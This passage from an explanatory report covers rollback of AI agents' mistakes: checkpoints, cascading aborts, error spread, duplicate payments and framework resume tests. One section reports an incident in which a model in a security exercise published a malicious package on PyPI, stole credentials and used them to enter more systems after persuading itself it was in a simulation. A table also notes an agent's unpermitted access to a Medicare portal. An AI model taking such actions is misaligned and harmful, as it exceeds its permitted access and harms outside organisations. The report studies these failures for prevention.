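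An undo can also damage work that someone began before the agent acted. If the agent's commit completes a merge that a developer had started, the documented undo loses the record that a merge was in progress. If the developer doesn't notice and commits again, the result is an ordinary commit, and the history no longer shows that the two branches were merged.

A similar loss can occur with staging, which is how developers choose what goes into their next commit. A developer may stage one version of a file and then keep editing it. If an agent then clears the staging area, the working file is unchanged, but staging it again picks up the newer version instead of the one the developer had chosen to commit.

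All these files and databases were synthetic, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how often they do. Each later writer also finished before the rollback began, so the experiments didn't test simultaneous writes. A guard may find a file unchanged, and a colleague may then save a new version just before the guard writes the old one back. A database can prevent this for a single row by checking and writing in one step, but ordinary file operations usually don't.

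### Undo in coding tools

Some companies warn that their tools can cause this kind of loss. *Checkpoints*, part of the manual for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, explains that the agent saves a file's contents whenever it changes the file with its built-in editing tools. If the user later edits the file by hand or runs a formatting program on it, restoring the checkpoint discards those changes. Replit, a service for building applications, warns that a rollback removes all changes made after the chosen point. Users who notice the loss can recover their changes by rolling forward again.

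Checkpoints in Anthropic's Claude Code track only files that its editing tools have changed in the current session. According to the documentation, they normally don't capture edits made manually or in another session, unless those edits are in the same files. Restoring a checkpoint therefore leaves a colleague's other files alone, but it can erase the colleague's work in files that Claude has also edited. Anthropic recommends version control for permanent history.

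An undo can also revert other agents' work by accident. In a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user running several agents side by side reports that undoing one agent's changes also undid those of every other active agent back to that point. The user was on version 2.0.34, built on 29 October 2025. A reply said this looked like "a critical regression in the new multi-agent feature" and suggested trying version 2.0.40.

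This is one user's account, and the thread doesn't establish whether the newer version fixed the problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem in its survey of 12 agent frameworks, but it cites the same thread, so its entry isn't a second observation. The error is still plausible, because an undo based only on time can't separate one agent's work from another's. Undoing one agent's mistake can therefore also remove edits that other agents have made since.

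Another Cursor user reported the reverse problem, in which a rollback reverts too little and leaves part of the mistake behind, rather than reverting too much and destroying good work. The report, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, concerns a pre-release build from March 2026. The main agent had passed part of its task to subagents, and the rollback reverted only the main agent's changes, so the user had to remove the rest by hand.

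Agents can also destroy existing data when they try to clean up after a failure. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, in which a block of the agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome. Most of the harmful recoveries repeated an earlier change, but four deleted unrelated data that predated the failed block. Three of those four emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run.

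Most of these agents were retrying a task, not attempting a rollback, and one setup of a small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for three of the four deletions. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would destroy data in a deliberate undo. But they show that an agent can delete good data while trying only to repeat a step. In three of the calls that deleted data, the agent repeated an earlier request to add a product but added an option that emptied the cart first.

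*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) scores the correction of an error separately from the preservation of other data. It uses 129 situations, each containing a real error made by an agent. Ten of the 12 models tested continued from all 129 situations, and the other two from 75. The best model fully recovered in 16% of its cases without help and in 27% with guidance on the repair. Full recovery also requires finishing the original task and, in some settings, telling the user about the error, so many of the failures may not involve lost data.

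### Later work that used the mistake

Later work that would have happened anyway should clearly survive an undo. Whether to keep work that used the mistaken result is harder to decide. Korth and his co-authors keep it, mainly to avoid cascading aborts, in which cancelling one transaction forces the database to cancel every transaction that read its results.

O'Brien and Shapiro's *Undo for anyone, anywhere, anytime* describes Joyce, a system that records every change made by all the applications on a computer. It also records how the changes are related, such as which caused which and which can be reordered without affecting the result. When a user undoes an action, Joyce finds everything that depended on it, directly or through other actions. It removes the action and its dependents and keeps the rest, either by running compensating actions or by returning to a snapshot and replaying the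 changes it keeps.

Joyce refuses an undo that involves something nobody can reverse, such as a cheque that the system has printed and posted, or a file that the user has no permission to change. It also refuses if the undo would require reversing an action that didn't depend on the mistake. Otherwise, users can look at the result before they accept it. O'Brien and Shapiro describe the design but report no measurements. The design relies on programmers to declare how their applications' actions are related.

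Those declarations matter because, as O'Brien and Shapiro point out, only the application and the user can identify the real dependencies. By the 1990 definition, the sale of 15 depends on the agent's edit, because the database read the wrong count to subtract from it. The sale doesn't depend on the edit in the ordinary sense, because the customer would have bought the goods anyway. An undo that removed every transaction in dep(T) would still delete the sale, as restoring a snapshot does.

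Recent systems for agents use similar records. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that checks and repairs AI-generated workflows. The system rejects a compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one, so someone has to deal with the dependent record first. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses users changing an agent's instructions partway through a task. Restarting the whole task would throw away good work, so the system stops the steps that are no longer valid and repeats only the affected ones. If the record of which step used which result is incomplete, it may repeat more steps than necessary, which wastes computing time but avoids keeping stale results.

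### Restoring, merging or deferring

Restoring a snapshot is the crudest option, but its big advantage is that nobody has to understand the damage. If an agent has run a faulty script over hundreds of files, a merge may leave dozens of small errors that a full restore would remove. But a full restore also discards everything other people have done since the snapshot, and that loss grows with the detection delay and the number of people at work. At 09:10 the supplier could have written back 40 without losing anything, because the sale didn't come until 09:20.

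An operator can reduce this loss by saving the current state before restoring the old one. If the supplier also keeps its invoices elsewhere, someone can restore the count to 40, find the invoice for 15 units and enter it again. This is a manual version of the replay in Brown and Patterson's e-mail store. It works for a handful of sales but becomes tedious and error-prone after a busy week.

Merging keeps the later work but requires an undo step that suits the data. This is easy for a stock count, because addition and subtraction reverse each other. For a document or a program, the software can only tell whether two edits overlap, so it misses connections like the one between the delivery date and the crew's schedule. A colleague who knows the later work should therefore read the result, even when the software reports no conflict.

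Deferring to a person protects everybody's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place. While the supplier decides what to do, the count stays at 125 and the next salesperson may promise goods that don't exist. Waghmare and Sufi treat deferral as a safe outcome in their experiments. It is safe for the file, but they don't measure the harm from leaving the error in place or how often a real workplace would need to defer. With a warning beside the count, salespeople would at least know to check the shelf while they wait.

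To correct the stock count, the supplier should subtract 100 if the log shows only sales and deliveries since nine o'clock. Otherwise, it should put up the warning and ask the colleague who made the other change. If the agent has been working in a sandbox that nobody else uses, writing back the snapshot is the quickest option and the right one, because there is no intervening work to protect.

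## Automated systems that copy or act on the result before it is undone

While the supplier decides how to correct its stock count, programs keep reading it. The online marketplace copies the count every five minutes, so it copies a wrong figure about eight times between the agent's mistake at 09:00 and the rollback at 09:40. Each copy can lead to orders, and other websites may copy the marketplace's listing.

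A salesperson might notice that 125 units is more than the shelf can hold, but many programs don't check for this. They also act within minutes or seconds, so they may use a wrong result long before anyone finds the mistake.

### Following one change

Suppose several other programs also use the supplier's database and get the wrong count in different ways. How a program gets the wrong count largely determines whether it ever gets the right one.

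| Reader | How it gets the wrong count | What happens to its copy after the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Copies the count every five minutes | The next copy replaces it |
| Supplier's website | Shows a cached count, which is a temporary copy that saves a database query | It expires, perhaps after an hour |
| Search index | Takes in the count when the supplier rebuilds the index every half-hour | It stays until the next rebuild |
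| Sales forecast | Reads an event feed, which lists every change in order | A new entry can correct it, but the old entry stays in the feed |
| Warehouse-booking service | Receives a webhook, a message that one service sends another when something changes | It stays unless the rollback triggers another message |
| Purchasing agent | Reads the count and saves a note that the product is well stocked | It stays until the agent or a person revises the note |

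The marketplace recovers by itself because it replaces its whole copy each time. If the rollback leaves the count at 25, the listing will show 25 by 09:45. But if the marketplace accepted an order for 80 units at 09:35, later copies of the count won't cancel it, because the order is a separate record.

Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from AI agents' mistakes, notes that a system that only adds to its event log can retract an error by publishing a corrected event. This works only if the systems that read the log are still following it and can apply the correction. If a count was 100 too high, a forecasting system that keeps its own running total needs an entry that subtracts 100, while one that uses the latest count needs only the new figure.

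Restoring the supplier's database exactly can leave more errors in other systems than making a visible correction would. If the supplier corrects the count with an ordinary update, the database treats it as another change, and the feed and the webhook pass it on. If an operator instead restores the database's files from a snapshot, there is usually no change for them to pass on, so the programs that depend on them still have the wrong count.

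Other agents are among the hardest systems to correct because they often store conclusions instead of figures. Ding and colleagues' test of recoverability includes whether an operator can also roll back the information and decisions that an agent derived from a stored item. They warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, and that an old summary can override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks the summary higher. The purchasing agent's note might not contain the number 140, so a search for that wrong figure could miss it.

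### Withdrawing a software package

Public software registries have formal ways to withdraw what they publish. Python programmers install other people's code from the registry PyPI, often through programs that fetch packages automatically. A package's owner can "yank" a release to mark it as withdrawn, but installers can still fetch it (PyPI, 2024). The same post describes a newer quarantine feature, which is meant to block all installation of a project while administrators investigate. They can then lift the quarantine or remove the project.

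When an owner removes a package from PyPI, a stranger may take over its name, according to CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team. A program that still requests the old package could then install the stranger's code. PyPI routinely blocks reuse of a name when its administrators remove a package as malicious, but not when owners remove their own packages. Owners can avoid this risk by archiving the project instead.

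All these measures control what installers can fetch from PyPI in future. They don't uninstall a package from machines that already have it, and PyPI has no authority over copies on other servers. StableBuild, an outside service, keeps copies of deleted packages. In a thread on Python's discussion forum, *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, one user asks for a clear way to contact StableBuild about removing a package from its cache. By then, the service had added warnings to packages that a public list identifies as malicious. These warnings help people who look at the index, but they don't remove the copies.

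Copies can also outlive the original by accident. In The Daily Swig's *Two packages lay undiscovered for 10 months*, a researcher describes a tool that was no longer on PyPI but remained on some older mirrors, which are sites that duplicate the registry. Even a quick removal may achieve little. In the article's main case, PyPI removed a malicious package called dpp-client in December 2021, on the day the researcher reported it, but it had been available since February and people or programs had already downloaded it more than 10,000 times.

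### The dependency set

An action's dependency set is everything that read its result before the rollback, directly or through another reader. For the stock count, the set includes the marketplace, the purchasing agent and the salesperson. It also includes a price-comparison site that copied the marketplace's listing but never connected to the supplier's database.

The dependency set is wider than dep(T), the group of dependent transactions in Korth and his co-authors' model, because it includes outside programs and people as well as transactions in one database. It includes a program that read the count even if the program immediately discarded it, since the program may already have placed an order.

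A reader in the set may still have done correct work, as the colleague's genuine sale of 15 units shows. The set lists places to check, and on a busy system most of them may be fine.

The old figure can also reach new readers after the rollback. If the supplier corrects the database at 09:40 and the marketplace next copies it at 09:45, a shopper at 09:43 still sees the old figure. Strictly, this shopper isn't in the dependency set, but someone tracing the damage should include them. The rollback stops the database from spreading the old figure, but each stale copy can keep spreading it until that copy is replaced or removed.

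### Cascading aborts

A cascading abort, which Korth and his co-authors wanted to avoid, cancels all dependent work, including that of indirect readers.

Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of a database textbook, give an example with two numbers, *x* and *y*, that both start at 1:

1. Transaction T₁ changes *x* to 2.
2. Transaction T₂ reads *x* and, having seen the 2, changes *y* to 3.
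3. T₁ aborts, so the database restores *x* to 1.
4. T₂ has used a value that should never have existed, so the database aborts it too and restores *y* to 1.

The chain can be longer. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, *Schedule Properties*, show a transaction that has to abort because of another with which it shares no data, since it had read from a transaction in between. The comparison site is linked to the supplier in the same indirect way.

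A cascade works only while the dependent transactions have not committed. If T₂ has already committed when T₁ aborts, the database must either undo T₂'s change to *y*, which committing was supposed to make permanent, or keep a result based on a value that it has withdrawn. Bernstein and his co-authors write of this choice, "Either way we are doomed." They therefore require T₂ to wait to commit until every transaction it has read from has committed, and they call a sequence of transactions that obeys this rule "recoverable".

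Aborts can cascade even in recoverable sequences, and the textbook gives two reasons to avoid this. The database has to track which transactions have read from which others, and a single abort can force an uncontrollable number of other transactions to abort. In practice, designers go further and hide a transaction's changes until it commits, as in Gray's model, so an abort affects no other transaction.

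This protects readers from transactions that abort, but not from committed mistakes. An agent's tool may commit each change as soon as it makes it, as the SQLite tool in Waghmare and Sufi's tests did. Everyone who then reads the wrong stock count reads a committed value, so the database does not delay them. When someone discovers the mistake forty minutes later, the readers have committed too. The sequence still meets the textbook's definition of "recoverable", which concerns only transactions that abort.

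### Readers in other organisations

A cascading abort is possible only when a system can identify everyone who read the result and cancel their work. A database can do this for its own transactions, but the supplier cannot tell which of the marketplace's customers read the result, or cancel what they did with it.

Even inside one company, the list of actions that depend on a result may be incomplete. Bernstein and his co-authors describe a user who reads one transaction's output on a screen and types a related figure into another. The second transaction now depends on the first, but the database has no record of the link, so it can't abort the second when the first fails. They blame the user for not waiting for confirmation that the first transaction had committed. Waiting for that confirmation wouldn't protect a program that copies an agent's committed mistake, because the transaction containing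 the mistake has already been confirmed.

The supplier may know that the marketplace copied the count but not which comparison sites then copied it from the marketplace. Even if the supplier could find every copy, it would have to ask each owner to act, and the owners have commitments of their own. For example, the marketplace may have told a buyer that the goods are on the way. The buyer would see a cancellation as a new breach, whatever the supplier's database shows.

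*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs an agent's tool calls as transactions. The system aborts and retries a transaction that is waiting to commit if an earlier one changes something it has read. This works for agents whose calls all pass through the system. But when an agent reserves a hotel room, the request goes to the hotel at once, so the hotel and anyone who checks its availability can see the reservation before the transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, the system cancels the reservation but can't undo what others did while the room looked taken.

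Mohammadi and colleagues accept this as a trade-off of working with unmodified services. Protection inside the system also depends on someone correctly listing what each tool reads and changes. If the list is too narrow, agents can act on outdated values without triggering an abort.

### How quickly an error can multiply

A simple model shows why the detection delay matters so much when programs copy from one another. Suppose that time passes in equal cycles, and that each system with the error passes it to *m* new systems in the cycle after receiving it. The error starts in one system, reaches *m* more in the first cycle, *m*² more in the second, and so on. After *k* cycles the total is

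1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ = (*m*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*m* − 1).

The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum by *m* and subtracting the original sum, which cancels everything except the last new term and the initial 1. The formula doesn't work for *m* = 1, where the total is *k* + 1. The table uses five-minute cycles and counts the original system.

| New systems per affected system (*m*) | Total after 20 minutes (4 cycles) | Total after 40 minutes (8 cycles) |
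|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 31 | 511 |
| 3 | 121 | 9,841 |

With *m* = 2, doubling the delay multiplies the total by more than sixteen. Half the systems receive the error in the final cycle, so finding the mistake five minutes earlier would leave 255 affected instead of 511. The total depends on the number of cycles in the delay, so if the programs copied every two and a half minutes, the error would reach 511 systems in 20 minutes.

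When *m* is below 1, the error dies out by itself. This is probably usual, because most programs that read a stock count only show it to someone and don't pass it to other programs. The values in the table are illustrations, not measurements of how agents' mistakes spread.

The model rests on several assumptions:

- Every system passes the error on exactly once. If each affected system instead reached two new ones in every cycle, the total would triple each time, to 81 after 20 minutes and 6,561 after 40.
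- No system receives the error twice.
- No program rejects the wrong value, and no newer value replaces it.
- All the systems work at the same pace.
- There are always more systems for the error to reach.

Real spread levels off because these assumptions fail. If only 200 systems exist and each affected one passes the error to two of them at random, nearly every recipient is new at first. Later, more and more recipients already have the error, so the number of affected systems is roughly 27 after 20 minutes and 130 after 40. People also become more likely to notice an error as it spreads.

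An error can also reach millions of machines in a single step, rather than through a chain, when one company sends the same update to all its customers. The detection delay then matters mainly while machines are still connecting to receive the update.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update of this kind in July 2024. It rolled the update back promptly, but most of the damage remained. The incident is well documented, though it wasn't an AI agent's action.

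CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released new configuration data for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The data contained 21 input fields, but the software was designed for 20, and the mismatch made Windows crash, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). A bug in the program that should have caught the mismatch let it through. CrowdStrike had released four similar updates without trouble in March and April, which had given its staff confidence in the process.

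Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Crash reports can't provide a full count, because Microsoft collects them only from customers who choose to share them (*Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, 2024).

The withdrawal protected any computer that was off or disconnected during those 78 minutes and came online afterwards. Many of the others couldn't receive the correction, because the fault had broken the connection that CrowdStrike had planned to send it over. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* told customers to use a manual workaround if their machines kept crashing and couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file.

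Staff therefore had to repair many machines by hand, and CrowdStrike did not introduce automated methods until 22 July. It reported that the number of its Windows installations online had returned to more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines recovered.

The crashes disrupted activities that no software company could roll back. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they had built to watch for ransomware attacks. It regularly checks whether hospitals' internet-facing services respond. They found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data. They examined 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as directly related to patient care, including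 systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the hospital services they timed recovered within six hours, but about 8% took longer than two days.

Tully and colleagues observed the hospitals' networks from outside, so they couldn't confirm that staff were unable to use every unresponsive service, and they didn't measure harm to patients. They cite reports of cancelled operations and thousands of cancelled flights. A hospital can offer a patient another date, but this only compensates for the delay, and its value depends on how well the patient could wait.

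CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. When a mistake would otherwise reach everyone at once, staged release is likely to help more than a faster withdrawal, because the company can see a crash before most customers have the update.

### A package published during a test

An AI agent caused a similar but much smaller incident in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, during a security exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that was meant for a fictional company's systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open.

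The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's automatic scanner, which installs new packages to check them. The package sent some of the company's credentials to where the model could collect them, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically.

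Removing the package stopped more systems from installing it from PyPI, but it did not reverse anything on the 15 systems that had already run it or recover the stolen credentials. The company could make the stolen copies useless by cancelling the credentials, but only after learning of the theft. Cancelling them couldn't undo whatever the model had read while the credentials still worked.

The company's detection delay was therefore much longer than the hour the package spent on PyPI. Anthropic began reviewing old test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and found this incident and two others the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

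The model also didn't know who would install the package. Anthropic says the model was unaware that the security company existed when it published the package. The model saw automatic scanners start to install it, but thought they were part of the exercise. Early in the run, the model had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't.

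Anthropic was reporting on its own model, so it had an obvious interest in giving a mild account, but the details it published are unflattering. It planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Fifteen systems is a small number because the package was new and no established software relied on it. When human attackers compromised litellm, a package that many programs already used, PyPI (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack. One machine can download a package many times, so the number of affected systems was probably lower. Thirteen users reported the problem to PyPI. The attack was part of a chain like the one in the spread model, in which attackers take credentials from developers' machines and use them to compromise more packages. PyPI notes that this cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials.

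### What a much larger accident would need

An agent's reversible action could cause a catastrophe through automated systems only if the error reached many of them, spread quickly and went undetected for long enough, and if some of those systems moved money or controlled physical things. Each of these conditions has occurred, but in different cases.

| Condition | Observed case | Cause |
|---|---|---|
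| Wide reach | A faulty update affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices | CrowdStrike's release process |
| Fast copying | Installers downloaded compromised litellm versions over 119,000 times during the attack | Human attackers |
| Late detection | OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice its agent's access to the Medicare portal | An AI agent |
| Physical or financial effects | Hospitals lost patient-care systems and airlines cancelled flights | CrowdStrike's release process |

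None of these cases includes a single agent action that meets all four conditions, so such an action is an extrapolation. The agents in the table and in Anthropic's report also lacked permission for what they did. An agent that routinely publishes updates to a popular package, with its owner's approval, would reach far more systems than the 15 that ran Mythos 5's package, without needing to be more capable. A mistaken update might also look like an ordinary release.

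One reason for doubt is that meeting one of the conditions tends to make another harder to meet. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update within 78 minutes because crashing computers are hard to miss, and an error that reaches thousands of companies has many chances to be noticed. Differences between computers also limit how far an error spreads. The update affected no Mac or Linux computers and less than 1% of Windows machines. But Microsoft pointed out that the effects were much wider than that share suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

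A plausible wrong value is probably more worrying than a crash. Vanlightly says agents' errors could lead to bad trades or damaged machinery, and notes that an agent's output can pass validation checks and still be seriously wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's agent updates product data and sets the load limit for a scaffold board 30% too high. Retailers' systems copy the limit overnight, and contractors' planning software copies it from the retailers. Nothing crashes, and the number looks reasonable. An engineer finds the mistake three weeks later, and the manufacturer corrects its own record in a few seconds.

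Safety margins, printed labels and experienced site managers would prevent many of the consequences, and most of the boards would never carry a load near the limit. Still, the manufacturer would have to find out which retailers had copied the number, which contractors had used it and which scaffolds were still standing. Until then, it could confirm only that the number on its own website had been corrected.

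## Mismatch between the agent and the world after a rollback

An agent keeps copies of its own results, and a rollback can miss those as well. After the supplier corrects its stock count to 25, the agent that made the mistake may still have a note that 100 units were delivered. When it next checks the count, it could conclude that the delivery was left out and add the 100 units again.

The opposite mismatch can cause the same error. If an operator returns the agent to its state at 08:55 but leaves the database alone, the agent has no record of adding the 100 and may add them again.

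### The agent's separate stores

An agent has no single state that an operator can save and restore. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide it into four stores:

- the working context, which is the text the model receives at each step, together with the model server's stored calculations on that text
- the session history, a full transcript of the current run
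- persistent memory, the notes that the agent carries from one run to the next
- the environment, which is whatever the agent acts on.

The environment includes working files and outside services. Shah and Kathrotia point out that nobody can roll back a form submitted on a live website.

Most rollback tools cover only one or two of these stores. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) includes a table comparing its memory system with several such tools, including Anthropic's file checkpoints.

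| Tool | What it restores | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | One session's state and saved files | State shared between sessions, and outside services |
| Sessions in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Recent items in the conversation | Long-term memory |
| Memory revisions in Google's Vertex AI | One chosen memory entry | Other memory entries |
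| ChronoMem | The whole long-term memory | Outside services |
| Anthropic's file checkpoints | Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Files changed by shell commands |

According to Anthropic's *file checkpointing* guide, checkpoints don't track changes the agent makes through shell commands. If the agent edits one file directly and runs a script that changes ten others, a rewind restores only the first file.

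The rewind feature in Google's ADK restores a session's state and files to their condition before a chosen request. It keeps the cancelled requests in a log for auditing but leaves them out of the text it sends to the model, so the model, in Google's words, "effectively forgets" them. It does not roll back state that belongs to the user or to the whole application.

Suppose an agent changes the delivery address in a customer's profile, orders some goods and is then rewound. The goods are still on their way, and the new address remains if the profile is user-level state. The log still contains both actions, but the model no longer receives that part of it.

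### A payment made twice

Zheng and colleagues show how this kind of forgetting can cost money:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the transfer, which the bank completes.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The reply is malformed and crashes the agent.
4. The framework, which is the software that runs the agent, restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
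5. The agent finds a payment request that it has no record of having met. It makes up a new reference number and pays again.

Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers. This is a form of the output commit problem.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scenario in Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that checks for repeated reference numbers. All 10 restored runs produced a duplicate payment and none of the 10 runs without restoration did, so it is unlikely that the model simply tends to pay twice.

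The experiment doesn't show how often agents pay twice in practice, because the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the payment. They used one model and no real services. Ten runs are also too few to show that a duplicate payment is certain. Even if the true rate were 75%, about one in 18 such experiments would produce duplicates in all ten runs. An agent could avoid the error by first checking the account's recent transfers, if its tools allow that, but nothing in its restored context gives it a reason to check.

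### Why duplicate checks fail

Payment services commonly guard against duplicate payments by storing each request's reference number. If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the caller resends the request with the same number. The service recognises the number and returns the original result without paying again.

Other protections work on the caller's side. Some systems record the random values a program generates and supply the same values when they run it again. Others require the program that directs the work to make the same decisions on every run. All of these protections work only if the repeated request matches the original.

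A restored agent writes its request again, and Zheng and colleagues note that the new text can differ even when the model always picks its most likely next word, because of small rounding differences in the processors. The reference number in their example is a simpler problem, since an ordinary program that generated a new random number after a restore would also pay twice. But a programmer can save that number before the first attempt, whereas here the model generates it on each attempt.

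One remedy is to have the payment tool build the reference from the invoice number, so that the model doesn't choose it. This works if there is an invoice and the model names the right one. Comparing only the amount and the recipient would be riskier, because a user may intend to send Bob $500 twice.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves a general version of this difficulty for a run that pauses for a person's answer. Suppose the same answer arrives twice. The second may be an accidental repeat, which the system should ignore, or the person may want to run the step again. If the messages look identical, the system has to treat both cases the same way.

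Let *p* be the probability that the system runs the step again. It acts correctly with probability at most *p* if the person wants another run, and at most 1 − *p* if the repeat is accidental. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the two situations the system is wrong at least half the time. The system can avoid this if each message carries a mark that distinguishes a repeat from a new request. A payment's reference number is meant to do this, but the restored agent puts a new number on an old payment.

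### Reports from 12 frameworks

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of unwanted tool effects in all of them. They counted at least 45 reports in total, ranging from one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI to at least eight for LangGraph, a widely used library for building agents. The reports include resent emails in CrewAI, repeated charges in n8n and repeated commits in OpenHands. One of LangGraph's maintainers confirmed that the library re-executes work and acknowledged that the problem is difficult to fix.

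The survey counted reports and did not test the frameworks. A popular framework is likely to attract more reports, so the counts don't rank the frameworks by reliability. Several of the reported problems also don't involve restoration. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran again after the user approved it, and n8n's repeated charges came from automatic retries. The survey is good evidence that duplicate actions are a familiar problem, but weaker evidence of how often rollbacks cause them.

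### Tests of five frameworks

Khan, an independent researcher, measured what frameworks do when they resume a stopped run. The paper, from August 2026, sets out six requirements:

- A recovered run continues from the last recorded point, in the state recorded there.
- An effect that has already happened does not happen again on the same branch of the run.
- If someone deliberately gives a new answer at an earlier pause, the new branch follows that answer.
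- The framework refuses to save data that breaks the declared format.
- Each pause accepts one answer, and a stray repeat has no effect.
- Two recoveries from identical records make the same decisions about which steps to repeat.

The main tests use small Python programs in place of a language model, so differences in a model's wording can't affect the result. Each test stops the program at a chosen point, resumes it and counts the effects. Khan keeps this count outside the framework, because a framework's own records may look right even when an effect has happened twice. In some tests the program fails with an error, while in others Khan kills the whole process.

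| Framework | Completed effects after a restore | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeats a completed step after a crash, contrary to its documentation | Reuses the first answer when someone gives a different one, and saves invalid data without an error |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeats work before a wait in one of the two patterns tested, as its documentation warns | Follows a new answer correctly |
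| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeats a completed step, contrary to its documentation | The duplicate may not appear in the saved state |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeats nothing after a crash during a step, because it can't resume | Resumes correctly after a crash between steps |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeats nothing | Rejects altered state with an error |

CrewAI's results show why the outside count matters. In Khan's test, the first step adds 1 to a number and the second adds 10, so a correct run ends at 11. The program crashes in the second step. With one of CrewAI's ways of saving state, the resumed run starts from the saved 1, repeats the first step to get 2, and ends at 12, a wrong total that at least reveals the repeat.

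With CrewAI's newer checkpoints, the resumed run starts again from zero, repeats both steps and ends at 11. The total is correct, but the first step's external effect has happened twice. If that step charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, and CrewAI's saved state would not show it.

LangGraph doesn't repeat completed work when a run pauses for approval and then resumes, but it can repeat it after a crash. In a two-step test with five save operations, Khan killed the process after each save. In the four cases where the run was unfinished, the resumed run repeated completed work.

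A single approval in LangGraph can also trigger the same action several times if several processes resume the same paused run at once. With two processes sharing one database, the approved step ran twice in each of ten repetitions. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times. The risk lasts until the step finishes, because LangGraph doesn't treat the approval as used before then. A step that waits for a slow model therefore leaves more time for another process to repeat it.

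Khan also tested LangGraph with live models. When someone changed an answer at an earlier pause, LangGraph reused the old answer in all 40 runs with each of two Claude models. A better model can't correct this, because the framework never passes it the new answer.

No two frameworks behaved alike across the tests, so moving an agent from one to another may change how often its payments go through, even if its instructions stay the same. The tests covered particular versions under chosen conditions, and Khan makes no claim about how common the failures are in use. The code was still private when the paper appeared, which makes the results harder for others to check.

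These duplicates have a different cause from the one in the payment experiment. Khan's frameworks repeat a step even when the program is perfectly predictable. The bank would catch the duplicate if the repeated step used the same reference number, but not if the agent also writes a new one.

### Old beliefs in a restored world

A full rollback of the environment can leave an agent with information about a situation that no longer exists. Erasing everything the agent has learned would prevent this, but the agent might then repeat the mistake that led to the rollback.

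In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting knowledge from claims about the cancelled state. Their system restores the environment and the conversation to a checkpoint but keeps a separate memory of the goal, general facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason the last attempt failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current position, possessions and progress.

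For example, an agent might find a key in a drawer and use it to open a cupboard. After a rollback, it can still know that the key fits the cupboard, but it no longer has the key, and the cupboard is shut. Yu and colleagues recommend that the agent treat any observation that depended on a cancelled action as a record of the past and check it again.

The table shows how often each version of the system completed its task in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Every version used the model DeepSeek-V3.

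| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard agent, with neither rollback nor retained lessons | 67.89% |
| Rollback without retained lessons | 69.37% |
| Retained lessons without rollback | 70.48% |
| Both | 76.75% |

Rollback alone did little better than the standard agent. But the advantage of combining the two depends heavily on when the system reviews its progress. With a fixed review schedule, the combined version succeeded in 69.00% of tasks, slightly less than either part alone under the normal schedule. None of these comparisons isolates the harm caused by stale beliefs. The tests also ran in a simulation, which can restore its whole world, while a bank or a customer can't be restored that way.

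Long-term memory is often harder to roll back than a conversation. Su and colleagues observe that most agents' memory systems only add or overwrite entries, so an earlier version may no longer exist. The purchasing agent in the stock example may have saved a note that the product is well stocked, and rewinding the session that produced the note would not necessarily remove it.

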